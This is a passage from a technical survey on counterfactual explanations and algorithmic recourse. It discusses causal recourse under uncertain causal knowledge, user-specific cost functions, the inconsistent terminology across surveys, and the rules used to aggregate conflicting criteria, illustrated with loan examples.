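Karimi and colleagues also tried the approach on German credit data. The model classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The standard method recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, and predicted that the repayment period would fall to 22 months as a result. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 applicants, the standard method's actions required on average 39% more effort than theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

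The direction of this result was certain in advance because Karimi and colleagues prove that the easiest intervention can't require more effort than an action based on a counterfactual explanation, provided that the action is permitted and works. The size of the reduction in effort is more informative, but it depends on causal equations that they fitted to the data by linear regression. If those equations are wrong, the easier intervention may not work.

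### Working with incomplete causal knowledge

The basic method of causal recourse requires knowing which features affect which others, usually drawn as a graph of arrows, and the exact equation for each effect. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once and that the same equations will still apply when the person acts.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, show that no method can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They propose two alternatives that aim for a high probability of success. The first assumes that the unobserved terms are additive and normally distributed, and averages over the equations that could plausibly have produced the data. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant,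 so its advice is less specific to that applicant.

In the loan example, the required rise in income grows with uncertainty about how income affects debt. If the applicant is certain to put a third of any extra income towards debt, a rise of 6 is enough. If the share could be anywhere from a quarter to a half, safe advice has to assume a quarter, which requires a rise of 6⅔. If the bank doesn't know whether income affects debt at all, but can rule out that it increases debt, the applicant needs a rise of 10.

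The direction of an effect is often uncertain because several causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, give the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each explanation fails under the other, but a slightly harder action that sets both features works under either.

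Li and colleagues developed two methods for this problem. One searches for the easiest action that works under every candidate graph, and the other requires the action to work under only a chosen share of them. In one simulation, with 20 variables in a chain and 1,000 people, the strict method found an action for 341 people, and it actually worked for 251 of them. Requiring success under only 80% of the graphs raised the number of recommendations to 436, but only 184 of them actually worked. All 436 had passed a check against the fitted models. The relaxed rule allowed an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four.

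The strict rule can also leave nearly everyone without advice. Li and colleagues ran a partly simulated loan study with eight candidate graphs, in which applicants couldn't change their savings directly. The strict method found an action for only 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring success in half of the graphs produced an action for 202, and more applicants actually succeeded. Whether to relax the rule therefore depends on the application, and a lender would struggle to measure real success because it doesn't know the true causal model. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the graphs under which an action fails. Their methods also assume that the true graph is among the candidates.

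Some methods use causal knowledge more loosely. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) describes the method of Mahajan and colleagues as penalising candidates that violate known relations between features instead of excluding them. This could make the method less likely to select a candidate that adds a degree without adding any years, but a penalty doesn't show what would happen if the applicant acted. Surveys also disagree about whether causality should be grouped with facts about the user.

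### Costs that differ between people

A change that two people can both make may be much harder for one of them. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives the example of two applicants, one earning $8,000 and the other $1,200, who are both advised to earn $700 more a month. An ordinary distance gives both changes the same cost. Percentile costs can differ between these two applicants, but they are still the same for everyone with the same recorded features.

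Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, give each user their own cost function:

cost for user u = sum over features k of C(u, k)(x(k), e(k))

Each term measures how hard it is for that user to change feature k from its current value to the new one. It ranges from 0 (effortless) to 1 (the hardest possible change), and is infinite if the user can't make the change.

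Suppose two applicants each have an income of 40 and a debt of 20. The first can easily work more hours, so each unit of change in income costs 0.02 and each unit of change in debt costs 0.1. Candidate A then costs 0.5, B costs 0.2 and C costs 0.32, so B is best. The second applicant looks after a child and can't earn more, so B and C have an infinite cost and A is the only option. Because the two applicants' records are the same, a distance calculated from the records alone would pick the same candidate for both.

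The difficulty is that the method doesn't usually know these costs. Yadav and colleagues therefore generate many plausible cost functions by varying which features a person is willing to change, how much they prefer each one, and whether difficulty grows with percentiles or with the number of steps. They then look for a set of options that contains something cheap for as many of these imaginary users as possible:

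expected minimum cost = average, over the sampled cost functions, of the cost of the cheapest option in the set

Users can also name the features they would be willing to change, or specify the cost to them of every change, though Yadav and colleagues accept that people may find these costs hard to quantify.

Yadav and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true costs were hidden from it, and counted users as satisfied if at least one of ten options had a low enough cost for them. On census income data, the best version satisfied 76% of users, compared with 50% for the method of Ustun and colleagues and 2% for DiCE. On a dataset of criminal defendants, the figures were 84%, 66% and under 1%. The test favoured the new method because the simulated users' costs came from the same distribution that the method had sampled during its search, but Yadav and colleagues report that it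 still performed well when the two distributions differed. When human annotators stood in for 100 synthetic users, they preferred the new method's suggestions in 57% of cases and those of Ustun and colleagues' method in 25%.

These results show that allowing for varied preferences helps if people's preferences vary roughly as the simulation assumes, but they don't measure how hard real applicants would find each change.

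### Explanations in terms the user knows

Personalisation can also make an explanation easier to understand. Jeyasothy and colleagues describe a patient at risk of diabetes who is advised to lower their blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eat 50 g more carbohydrate. A patient who doesn't think in those terms might prefer to hear that running for 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kg would have the same effect on the prediction.

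Their method, KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation), represents the user's knowledge as a set of familiar features, E. It minimises

cost(e) = ‖x − e‖² + λ · (sum of (x(k) − e(k))² over the features k outside E)

The first part is the squared Euclidean distance. The second part counts changes to unfamiliar features again, multiplied by a weight λ that the user sets. If λ is zero, the method looks for the closest counterfactual in the usual way, and as λ grows, it moves towards changing only familiar features.

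Suppose that the loan applicant understands income but not how the bank calculates debt, so that income is the only feature in E:

| Candidate | Change in income | Change in debt | KICE cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −5 | 25 + 25λ |
| B | +10 | 0 | 100 |
| C | +6 | −2 | 40 + 4λ |

Among these three, A has the lowest objective value when λ is below 5/7, C when λ is between 5/7 and 15, and B when λ is above 15. A hard rule against changing debt would select B whatever the value of λ.

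If the method can choose any values, not just these three candidates, it never quite reaches B. The best solution raises income by 10(1 + λ)/(5 + λ) and lowers debt by 20/(5 + λ). With λ = 0 this is candidate D, and with λ = 5 it is C. Even with λ = 95, the solution lowers debt by 0.2. A penalty can make a change to an unfamiliar feature very small, but the explanation still has to mention it. An applicant who doesn't understand debt may find a change of 0.2 as confusing as a change of 2.

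Jeyasothy and colleagues chose a penalty because a hard rule can leave people with no explanation. KICE searches for a solution with a version of Growing Spheres that samples points in ellipses, which are narrower in the directions of unfamiliar features. Like the original, it requires no dataset.

They compared KICE with ordinary Growing Spheres and with a strict version that considers only changes to familiar features. The classifier was a support vector machine in every case. The table shows average squared changes, with the part due to unfamiliar features in brackets:

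| Dataset | Growing Spheres | KICE | Familiar features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.32 (0.14) | 0.42 (0.08) | 1.48 (0) |
| Boston housing | 1.48 (0.70) | 1.72 (0.13) | 2.26 (0) |
| Breast cancer | 8.82 (7.27) | 10.74 (1.25) | 22.42 (0) |

On the breast cancer data, KICE reduced the change to unfamiliar features by 83% but increased the total change by 22%. On the half-moons data, it reduced the change to unfamiliar features by 43% and increased the total change by 31%. The strict version found no counterfactual for 20% of the half-moons instances and 11% of the breast cancer instances, and the averages leave these instances out.

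KICE also had the lowest value of its own cost function on all three datasets, as expected, since it is designed to minimise it. The balance between the two kinds of change depends on λ, which Jeyasothy and colleagues chose for each dataset to get interesting results. They give values of 4 for half-moons, 1 for Boston housing and 6 for breast cancer, although the costs they report for Boston imply a value of about 3.

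The larger limitation is that no users took part. Jeyasothy and colleagues simulated a user's knowledge by training a shallow decision tree on the data and treating the features it used as the ones the user knew. Such a tree selects features that predict the outcome well, so changing them is likely to affect the classifier. A real patient may be familiar with less predictive features, and KICE would then have to make larger changes or rely more on unfamiliar features.

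Familiarity is also different from actionability. Everyone understands age, so KICE would add no penalty for making the applicant ten years younger, even though the applicant can't do that. Jeyasothy and colleagues show that their general framework can also express Ustun and colleagues' action set, by adding a very large penalty to any change outside it. A method could use both familiarity and actionability, but it would need a separate list of features for each.

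### Matching or complementing what the user knows

KICE is based on the assumption that an explanation should use features the user already understands. Jeyasothy and colleagues point out that the opposite aim can be just as reasonable, since an explanation confined to familiar features may teach the user nothing new. They illustrate both aims with surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complicated one. A method can match the user's knowledge by minimising the number of unfamiliar features in the surrogate, or complement it by minimising the number of familiar ones.

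The same reversal would work for counterfactuals, though KICE implements only the first aim. If the second part of the cost penalised changes to income instead of debt, the cost would be 25 for A, 100 + 100λ for B and 40 + 36λ for C. A would have the lowest cost for every λ. The fact that the applicant understands income therefore supports B under the first aim and A under the second.

The better aim depends on why the person wants an explanation. An applicant deciding what to do next may want familiar terms, while a loan officer who already knows that income matters may want to learn what else the model uses. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction for a model that predicts house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the value of a house, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from their own estimate. A list of the features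 a person knows doesn't include this purpose, so someone has to find it out separately.

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues later added KISM, a method for surrogate models, in *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (2023). They observe that explanation methods still rarely take user knowledge into account.

### Where user information comes from

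Designers can write general rules and use a dataset to estimate how hard a change usually is, but neither will tell them that one applicant's loan forbids early repayment. The most direct way to find out is to ask the applicant. Jin and colleagues had 32 people without technical training choose and sort cards showing different forms of explanation for four kinds of decision. Designers can use this kind of study to learn what people want from an explanation before anyone builds the system, but not to learn the details of each future applicant.

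*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work let users provide information without defining what personalisation meant. It defines personalisation as individual actionability, which consists of hard constraints on which features a particular person can change and soft constraints that record the person's preferences about new values and costs. For example, "I can't repay early" is a hard constraint, and "I would rather work more than sell my car" is a soft one.

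An interface can also remove the need for people to describe their preferences in advance. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* presents Feature Space Navigator, which gives the user a slider for each feature. Colours along the slider show how the model's score would change, and update after every move. In a demonstration with German credit data, a hypothetical applicant first reduces the loan amount, which improves the score but not enough. The applicant then changes the repayment period and the model approves the loan, without the applicant having to put a number on how hard either change would be.

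The tool lets users judge what is feasible, since they know most about it and can consider circumstances that no dataset records. But they also have to do the searching themselves, and the tool has no causal model. When an applicant moves the income slider, the debt slider doesn't move, even if one would affect the other in real life. The tool has been demonstrated only through examples, without a user study.

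A fixed cost function also doesn't adjust to what people do. The same work describes a lender that assumes a degree is easier to obtain than a new job, and keeps recommending degrees even though applicants consistently change jobs instead. Updating the costs from these choices could improve later advice, but it might also treat necessity as preference, since people who can't afford to study would appear to prefer changing jobs.

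Information about individual users can also affect comparisons between groups. Ustun and colleagues found that the cost of recourse could differ between men and women even when the model didn't use gender. Budde and colleagues report that accounting for individual constraints and preferences can reveal further differences between social groups in the cost and plausibility of the recommended actions. A lender that assumes a given change is equally hard for everyone could therefore conclude that its model offers two groups equal recourse when one group would find the changes much harder to make.

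## Where do the surveys disagree about names and categories?

The surveys often use one word for several criteria, or several words for the same criterion. Readers can resolve these differences by comparing the formulas, but that doesn't settle disagreements about what information a method needs or which candidates it should reject.

### Words with several meanings

In most surveys, proximity means a small distance between the candidate and the instance. Verma and colleagues use the word this way in their list of evaluation measures, and the 2022 survey gives it as another name for similarity. But in the table by Laugel and colleagues, proximity means nearness to observed data.

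That meaning goes back to *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, which used distance to real cases to define plausibility:

proximity(e) = d(e, a) / d(a, b)

Here a is the candidate's nearest correctly classified case of the same class, and b is the case of that class nearest to a. In the loan example, the two approved applicants are 13 apart and candidate A is 8 from the nearer one, so A scores 8/13, or about 0.62. C scores 1/13, or about 0.08. Lower values are better under both meanings, so the confusion is easy to miss. Of the four loan candidates, A is nearest to the instance by L1 distance but scores worst on this measure.

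*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) adopted the measure for evaluation, and *CARE* (2021) made it a search objective. *ACE* uses "proximity" in both senses, for the distance term in its objective and for nearness to the data. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) adds a third sense, "causal proximity", which compares a feature's new value with the value predicted from its causes instead of with its original value.

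"Feasibility" has several meanings. Karimi and colleagues use it as a synonym for actionability. Verma and colleagues use it for a measure of whether a candidate satisfies causal constraints. The 2022 survey lists it as another name for both plausibility and actionability. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a counterfactual is feasible if a path through existing data points connects it to the instance.

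A counterfactual can be feasible in one of these senses and infeasible in another. Mahajan and colleagues describe a counterfactual that makes a person three years younger. People who are one, two and three years younger but otherwise the same probably exist, so the counterfactual is feasible in the sense that a path through real cases leads to it. But nobody can get younger, so it is infeasible in the senses that involve action or causation.

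The varied terminology may also explain why the 2022 survey includes no measure of causality. Its stated reason is that no paper had defined one, but two years earlier Verma and colleagues had listed "causal constraint satisfaction (feasibility)" and credited Mahajan and colleagues with using it.

The 2022 survey and Amgoud and Cooper measure minimality by the number of features changed, so the word means sparsity. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* uses it to mean a small distance and recommends preferring sparsity to minimality, which would make no sense under the 2022 survey's definition because the two terms mean the same thing there.

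"Robustness" also has two meanings. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a robust counterfactual stays valid when the data or the model changes, while stability means that similar people get similar explanations. The 2022 survey uses "robustness" as another name for stability. A method that is robust only in that sense could still give advice that fails after retraining, so a bank that plans to retrain its model should be careful with the term. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* points out that a method that always returned the same explanation would be perfectly stable, even if that explanation was wrong.

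Sometimes one idea has several names. Laugel and colleagues' table lists "justification", which *CARE* calls "connectedness". The 2022 survey mentions the same idea as one way to check plausibility.

### Four places for causality

Laugel and colleagues classify causality under the user-context criteria because they see it as part of actionability. If changing one feature also changes another, a person may be unable to reach a candidate counterfactual that treats the two features as independent.

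Verma and colleagues list causality as a separate objective and state that the loss function accounts for it, but their final equation has terms only for validity, distance, sparsity and closeness to the data. Mahajan and colleagues' causal proximity is an example of what a causality term could look like.

The 2022 survey also defines causality separately but connects it to plausibility. Under its definition, a counterfactual must maintain every known causal relation that involves a changed feature. In the survey's example, a loan's interest rate rises with its length, so a counterfactual with a longer loan and the old rate would describe an unrealistic contract for any borrower.

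Karimi and colleagues don't treat causality as a criterion, and their large table has no column for it. In their formulation, a causal model determines which profile an action produces, so adding the model changes the problem from finding a profile to finding an action.

The loan example shows that these placements can lead to different choices. For the applicant who puts a third of any extra income towards debt, the predicted debt is 33⅓ − income/3. The causal distance below adds the change in income to the gap between the candidate's debt and the predicted debt:

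| Candidate | Ordinary L1 distance | Predicted debt | Candidate's debt | Causal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 15 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| B | 10 | 16⅔ | 20 | 10 + 3⅓ = 13⅓ |
| C | 8 | 18 | 18 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

A strict reading of the 2022 survey's definition rules out A, because a debt of 15 doesn't fit an income of 40. Mahajan and colleagues' distance penalises this mismatch, but A still ranks first. In Karimi and colleagues' formulation, A is the result of paying 5 off the debt directly, for instance by selling a car.

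The strict check goes wrong here because it ignores the applicant's own intervention. Someone who acts on a feature often breaks its usual relation to its causes, and that can be the purpose of the action. The check works better for relations that nobody can break, such as the fact that studying for a degree takes time.

### Does a causal graph describe the user or the world?

The way Laugel and colleagues classify causal knowledge suggests that it is information about the user. Karimi and colleagues instead describe the causal graph as a model of nature and represent the individual's circumstances in the action set.

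Mahajan and colleagues similarly distinguish global from local feasibility. A counterfactual is globally feasible if it is valid, stays within the possible range of each feature and satisfies the constraints of the causal model. It is locally feasible if it also satisfies a particular user's constraints, such as family ties that make it hard to move to another city. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) uses the same two levels, with domain experts supplying the causal constraints and end users supplying the personal ones.

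The distinction affects who can use a causal method. Mahajan and colleagues' method can work with partial knowledge, such as the rules that age can't fall and that more education takes more years. An adviser who knows nothing about the applicant can still know these rules, but might conclude from Laugel and colleagues' table that they can't use causal methods.

Karimi and colleagues note that observational data alone don't determine the causal graph or its equations. Causal knowledge therefore doesn't fit well under either X or U in Laugel and colleagues' table, and a separate input for knowledge about the world would be clearer.

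Their placement does make sense for some of the numbers in a causal model, because the strength of an effect may depend on the person even when the arrows in the graph describe the world in general, as they usually do. Extra income can reduce debt for applicants in general, but the one-third share is this applicant's own habit, and another applicant might spend the whole raise.

User preferences and feasibility constraints can also get mixed up when a method learns from feedback. In a second method from Mahajan and colleagues, people label counterfactuals as feasible or infeasible, and the generator learns to produce more of the feasible ones. Verma and colleagues say this method learns the user's preferences, while Mahajan and colleagues say it learns feasibility constraints. An "infeasible" label could mean that nobody can get a degree overnight or that one person doesn't want to move,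 and the label doesn't record which. A generator trained on one person's answers could therefore apply that person's limits to everyone.

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* leaves causal models out of scope, notes that modelling causal structure is often infeasible in practice, and suggests that actionability and plausibility can substitute for it. Mahajan and colleagues argue that statistical constraints are not enough, and give the counterexample of advising someone to get a master's degree without getting older. This advice can count as both actionable and plausible, because it changes only a feature the person can act on, and other people of the same age may well have the degree.

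The disagreement depends partly on how much "actionability" covers. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also requires actionable changes to be compatible with one another, which would exclude the instant degree. But applying this definition still requires knowing which changes are incompatible, so it moves part of the causal problem into actionability without solving it.

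### Are actionability and plausibility distinct?

Karimi and colleagues argue that actionability and plausibility are distinct, because actionability restricts what a person does and plausibility restricts the profile that results. In their example, a doctoral student is refused a visa. Students from other countries with the same gender, field and academic record have probably received visas, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student can't act on it.

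Conversely, a person may be able to take every step in a recommendation and end up with a profile that is rare or absent in the data, where the model can't classify with much confidence. In the loan example, an applicant with savings could reach candidate A by paying off 5 of the debt, even though no approved customer in the records is close to A.

Karimi and colleagues also make this distinction in their equations. The search for an explanation restricts profiles to the plausible set P. The search for a recommendation instead restricts actions to A(x), so its result may be implausible. They suggest using both restrictions where the setting calls for it.

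*Counterfactual Training* (2026) presents a way to train models so that their counterfactuals are plausible and actionable, and it too defines the two properties separately. A counterfactual is plausible if it is highly probable among inputs of the target class, and actionable if it respects limits on how the input can change. Those limits can come from end users or from the model's owners, so even actionability doesn't always depend on information about the user.

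Verma and colleagues are less consistent. They separate actionability from realism in their loss function, where an action set limits the search and a penalty keeps candidates close to the data. But in their list of evaluation measures, they describe distance to the training data as a way to capture both. A counterfactual that changes the student's birthplace could score very well on that measure, even though the student can't make that change.

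*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists the two properties separately but describes a plausible counterfactual as one that comes from the data and is "thus" achievable in real life. The visa case is a counterexample because only people born elsewhere can achieve the profile.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, classifies its actionability measure under plausibility and fidelity. The difference is mostly in the labels, because the measure is still the share of counterfactuals that satisfy a set of explicit constraints, not their resemblance to data. The review also uses "plausibility" more broadly than the counterfactual surveys do, since it includes a measure of whether different inputs get different explanations.

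There is some reason to let the two criteria overlap. According to the 2022 survey, a list of changeable features can miss impossible combinations, such as a particular job in a place where nobody can do it. A dataset might reveal the problem, because it would include no one with that job there. But that absence is only a warning sign, since the dataset may be small or the job may be new.

The surveys also classify age differently. The 2022 survey gives it as an example of a feature that a counterfactual should never change. Verma and colleagues give it as an example of a changeable feature, and Karimi and colleagues allow it only to increase. Suppose the best advice for someone is to get a degree that takes three years. A method that holds age fixed must reject any counterfactual with the degree if it accounts for the time a degree takes, and otherwise it may suggest getting the degree instantly.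 Only a method that lets age increase can describe the person with the degree and three years older.

### What counts as sparse or diverse?

Laugel and colleagues write that researchers seem to agree on closeness and sparsity as objectives, but Karimi and colleagues report disagreement about sparsity. Verma and colleagues favour sparsity but find no consensus on how many changes are too many, though one method in their survey allows at most two.

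Part of the difficulty is deciding what a sparsity limit should count. Karimi and colleagues give two versions, one that counts the features that differ in an explanation and one that counts the features a person acts on in a recommendation. When extra income automatically reduces debt, candidate C changes two features but requires only one action. A limit of one would therefore exclude C as an explanation but allow it as a recommendation.

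A sparsity penalty, which counts changed features, can also favour unrealistic advice. Earning a degree takes time, so a realistic counterfactual changes both education and age, but the penalty favours an impossible one that changes only education. This is a good reason not to apply the penalty to features that change only as a consequence of something else.

Diversity raises a more basic classification problem, because a single candidate can't be diverse. The 2022 survey and Amgoud and Cooper define it as a property of a set of counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues leave it out of their table of criteria for individual candidates but devote much of the rest of their paper to it. Karimi and colleagues treat it as a constraint that designers can add to the search, or as a possible result of running the search several times.

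Verma and colleagues treat diversity in two ways. Their main table records whether an algorithm can return several counterfactuals in one run, and their list of measures includes the distance between each pair. The table column alone is weak evidence of diversity. Three candidates with a debt of 20 and incomes of 50, 50.1 and 50.2 would count as several counterfactuals, but their average pairwise L1 distance is only about 0.13, compared with 10 for A, B and C. A constraint could rule out such near-copies by requiring each new candidate to be more than 1 away from the earlier ones.

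The column can also lead readers to overlook a useful method. Verma and colleagues mark the method of Ustun and colleagues as returning only one counterfactual, although elsewhere they cite it as an example of enforcing diversity with a constraint. Laugel and colleagues explain that the user does this by running the search again and excluding the earlier results. A developer who needs only a few options for each applicant may not mind the extra runs.

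### A scheme for image explanations

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* begins with what an explanation should achieve and derives its objectives from that. It takes three requirements from Swartout and Moore, who in 1993 proposed them for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning:

- Fidelity means that the explanation describes the model's behaviour correctly. The change to the image must be plausible, and the classifier must respond strongly to it.
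- Understandability means that the recipient can take in the explanation quickly. The paper interprets this as sparsity, measured in meaningful attributes instead of pixels.
- Sufficiency means that the explanation gives enough information to act on. The paper pursues this by generating diverse counterfactuals.

Suppose a classifier is almost undecided about whether a face is smiling. A faint change to many unrelated pixels might flip the prediction with the smallest distance from the original image. According to the paper, it is better to change only the mouth, and to change it clearly, because a person can then see what mattered.

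Laugel and colleagues instead want plausibility because unrealistic explanations are hard to understand and may seem absurd. By that reasoning, plausibility would belong under understandability. The image paper puts it under fidelity because an unrealistic change may exploit a quirk of the classifier and misrepresent its normal behavior.

An experiment in the paper supports this placement. Its classifier had learned to rely on the brightness of an image's background when it should have used a square in the foreground. The researchers tested each counterfactual on a second model trained to imitate the classifier. With the full method, 96.1% of the counterfactuals that had changed the classifier's prediction also changed the second model's. Without the component that keeps images realistic, the figure fell to 41.4%. The drop is large, though the experiment used only one artificial dataset.

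Fidelity doesn't always require realism, though. According to the image paper, a poor-quality image that exposes the features a classifier uses is more valuable than a beautiful one that doesn't. Plausibility therefore seems better described as a safeguard for fidelity than as part of it.

The same experiment gives weaker support for the link between sufficiency and diversity. The researchers used the counterfactuals to retrain the faulty classifier, with a simulated user correcting its mistakes. The full method removed 93.4% of its errors. Replacing the diversity component with simple random variation cut the diversity score from 95.5 to 7.4, but retraining still removed 89.9% of the errors. A classifier with several separate faults might have benefited more from varied explanations.

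The paper also uses "actionable" differently, for explanations that help someone find and fix faults in a model. A counterfactual showing that a loan model depends on race would be actionable for a developer in this sense, even though no applicant could act on it.

### The terms side by side

The table shows what each survey calls a property and where it places it. The image paper is included for comparison:

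| Property | Laugel and colleagues | Verma and colleagues | Karimi and colleagues | 2022 survey | *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small distance to the instance | Closeness; general | Part of the basic loss; "proximity" as a measure | Dissimilarity; the quantity to minimise | Similarity or proximity | Minimality; less important than sparsity |
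| Few features changed | Sparsity; general | Sparsity; a loss term | Sparsity; an optional constraint | Minimality or sparsity | Sparsity; under understandability |
| Resemblance to real cases | Several criteria, including density and proximity; data-context | Data manifold closeness; a loss term | Plausibility; a limit on profiles | Plausibility, feasibility or reliability | Plausibility; under fidelity |
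| Changes the person can make | Actionability; user-context | Actionability; a limit on the search | Actionability or feasibility; a limit on actions | Actionability or feasibility | No equivalent |
| Consistency with causal relations | Causality; user-context | Causality; a separate objective; "feasibility" as a measure | Part of the problem itself | Causality; separate but tied to plausibility | No equivalent |
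| Differences within a set | Diversity; outside the table of criteria | A column for several counterfactuals; a measure | Diversity; an optional constraint | Diversity; a property of a set | Diversity; under sufficiency |

In the first two rows, the surveys differ mostly in wording. A developer who wants a small distance or few changed features can choose the same method whatever a survey calls these aims, as long as the formula and its scale are the same. Whether a survey lists plausibility under fidelity or understandability also makes little difference unless it leads to a different test, such as checking candidates against a second model.

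The causality row matters more, because methods that a table groups together may solve different problems. Verma and colleagues mark three algorithms as causal. One, by Mahajan and colleagues, searches for a profile that fits the causal relations. The other two, both by Karimi and colleagues, search for actions. A developer who wants to tell applicants what to do would need one of the Karimi algorithms and would have to supply a causal graph.

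The actionability row can mislead in a similar way. FACE stands for "Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations", but Verma and colleagues mark it as not considering which features a person can change. Yet users can delete the links in its network that represent impossible changes. A developer who relied on Verma and colleagues' column would therefore reject a method that can respect an applicant's limits once someone specifies them.

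## What happens when the criteria conflict?

In the loan example, candidate A is closest to the applicant and candidate C is closest to a past approval. A method that considers both criteria needs a rule, called its aggregation, for choosing between the two candidates. Laugel and colleagues observe that designers usually justify their choice of criteria but rarely justify how they combine them, despite a large mathematical literature on aggregation.

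### Weighted sums

The simplest rule adds the criteria together. Let μ be the weight on nearness to past approvals:

total penalty = L1 distance to the instance + μ · L1 distance to the nearest approved applicant

| Candidate | Income | Debt | Distance to the instance | Distance to the nearest approved applicant | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 5 + 8μ |
| B | 50 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 10 + 6μ |
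| C | 46 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 8 + μ |
| D | 42 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 6 + 5μ |

Among A, B and C, A has the lowest penalty when μ is below 3/7, and C has the lowest when μ is above 3/7. B never has the lowest penalty, because C is better on both criteria. If D is added, A has the lowest penalty when μ is below 1/3, D when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and C when it is above 1/2.

KICE uses a weight in this way to balance closeness against familiarity, and Mahajan and colleagues add a causal penalty to a distance. The weight is hard to choose. If μ is 0.4, being one unit further from past approvals is as bad as having to change by another 0.4 units, and few applicants or lenders could say whether they agree. These two criteria at least share a unit, whereas a distance and a log-density do not. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) warns that objectives on different scales need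 especially careful weighting.

A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose the method also considers a candidate with an income of 43 and a debt of 16, which is 7 from the applicant and 4 from the nearest approval. None of the other four candidates is at least as good on both criteria. But no choice of μ would select this candidate, because its penalty, 7 + 4μ, is higher than D's whenever μ is below 1 and higher than C's whenever μ is above 1/3.

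Laugel and colleagues worry instead that a compromise may satisfy every criterion only partly. An applicant given a counterfactual by a method like that of Mahajan and colleagues may not realise that giving up some causal consistency could have made the change smaller.

### Priority orders and hard limits

Another approach is to put the criteria in order. A method can set a limit on one criterion and then optimise another among the candidates that remain. For example, Artelt and Hammer look for the closest candidate above a minimum density, and Ustun and colleagues look for the easiest action within a permitted set. Growing Spheres and LORE put closeness first and improve sparsity afterwards.

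In the loan example, suppose that a candidate must be within some distance of an approved applicant. With a limit of 8, the closest permitted candidate is A. With a limit of 5 it is D, and with a limit of 1 it is C. The limit therefore affects the choice as much as μ does, but it is easier to interpret, since a bank can say what it means for a profile to be within 5 of a real customer's. However, a limit can rule out every candidate, as a limit of 0.5 would for these four.

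Laugel and colleagues point out that a priority order also makes the search easier, because a method can compute in advance which candidates satisfy the top criterion. FACE, for example, builds its network of realistic links before it searches for a path.

A strict priority order uses the lower criteria only to break exact ties. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, therefore add a tolerance. Their method compares candidates on the most important criterion and moves to the next one if the difference is within the tolerance. They suggest a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.05 when each criterion runs from 0 to 1. They argue that people find it easier to say which criterion matters more than to justify a weight of 0.8 over one of 0.67.

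A tolerance can make pairwise comparisons circular, however. Suppose closeness comes first, nearness to past approvals comes second, and differences of up to 2 count as ties. D beats A because their distances of 6 and 5 tie and D is nearer to an approved applicant. C beats D because their distances of 8 and 6 also tie and C is nearer still. But A beats C because their distances of 5 and 8 differ by more than 2. The winner then depends on the order of the comparisons. Smaller tolerances make such circles less likely but don't rule them out.

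*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* describes a version, available in commercial optimisation software, that avoids the problem. The solver finds the best value of the top criterion, allows it to get slightly worse, and then optimises the next criterion. With an allowance of 2, the distance to the applicant can be at most 7, so only A and D qualify, and the solver picks D.

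### The half-moons and Boston experiment

Laugel and colleagues illustrated the effect of these choices on two datasets. One was half-moons, an artificial dataset with two features and two crescent-shaped classes, on which they trained a support vector machine with an accuracy of 0.99. The other was the Boston housing data, on which they trained a random forest with an accuracy of 0.86. They picked one instance at random from each dataset and explained it using two criteria, Euclidean closeness and the estimated density of the target class. They combined the criteria in several ways:

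- a weighted sum of the two
- the closest candidate above a minimum density
- the densest candidate within a maximum distance
- each criterion on its own

The resulting counterfactuals were widely scattered on both datasets and lay near different parts of the decision boundary. A person could therefore get very different advice from two methods with the same stated aims.

The experiment covers one instance per dataset and reports no average distance between the results, so it illustrates that the choice of rule can matter but doesn't show how often or by how much. Some scatter was inevitable because optimising one criterion alone ignores the other. For the Boston data, the evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which is designed to keep similar points together but can distort the distances between dissimilar ones.

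### Keeping the whole Pareto front

A method can also postpone the choice by returning the Pareto front, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Of the four loan candidates, A, C and D are on the front. B is not, because both C and D dominate it.

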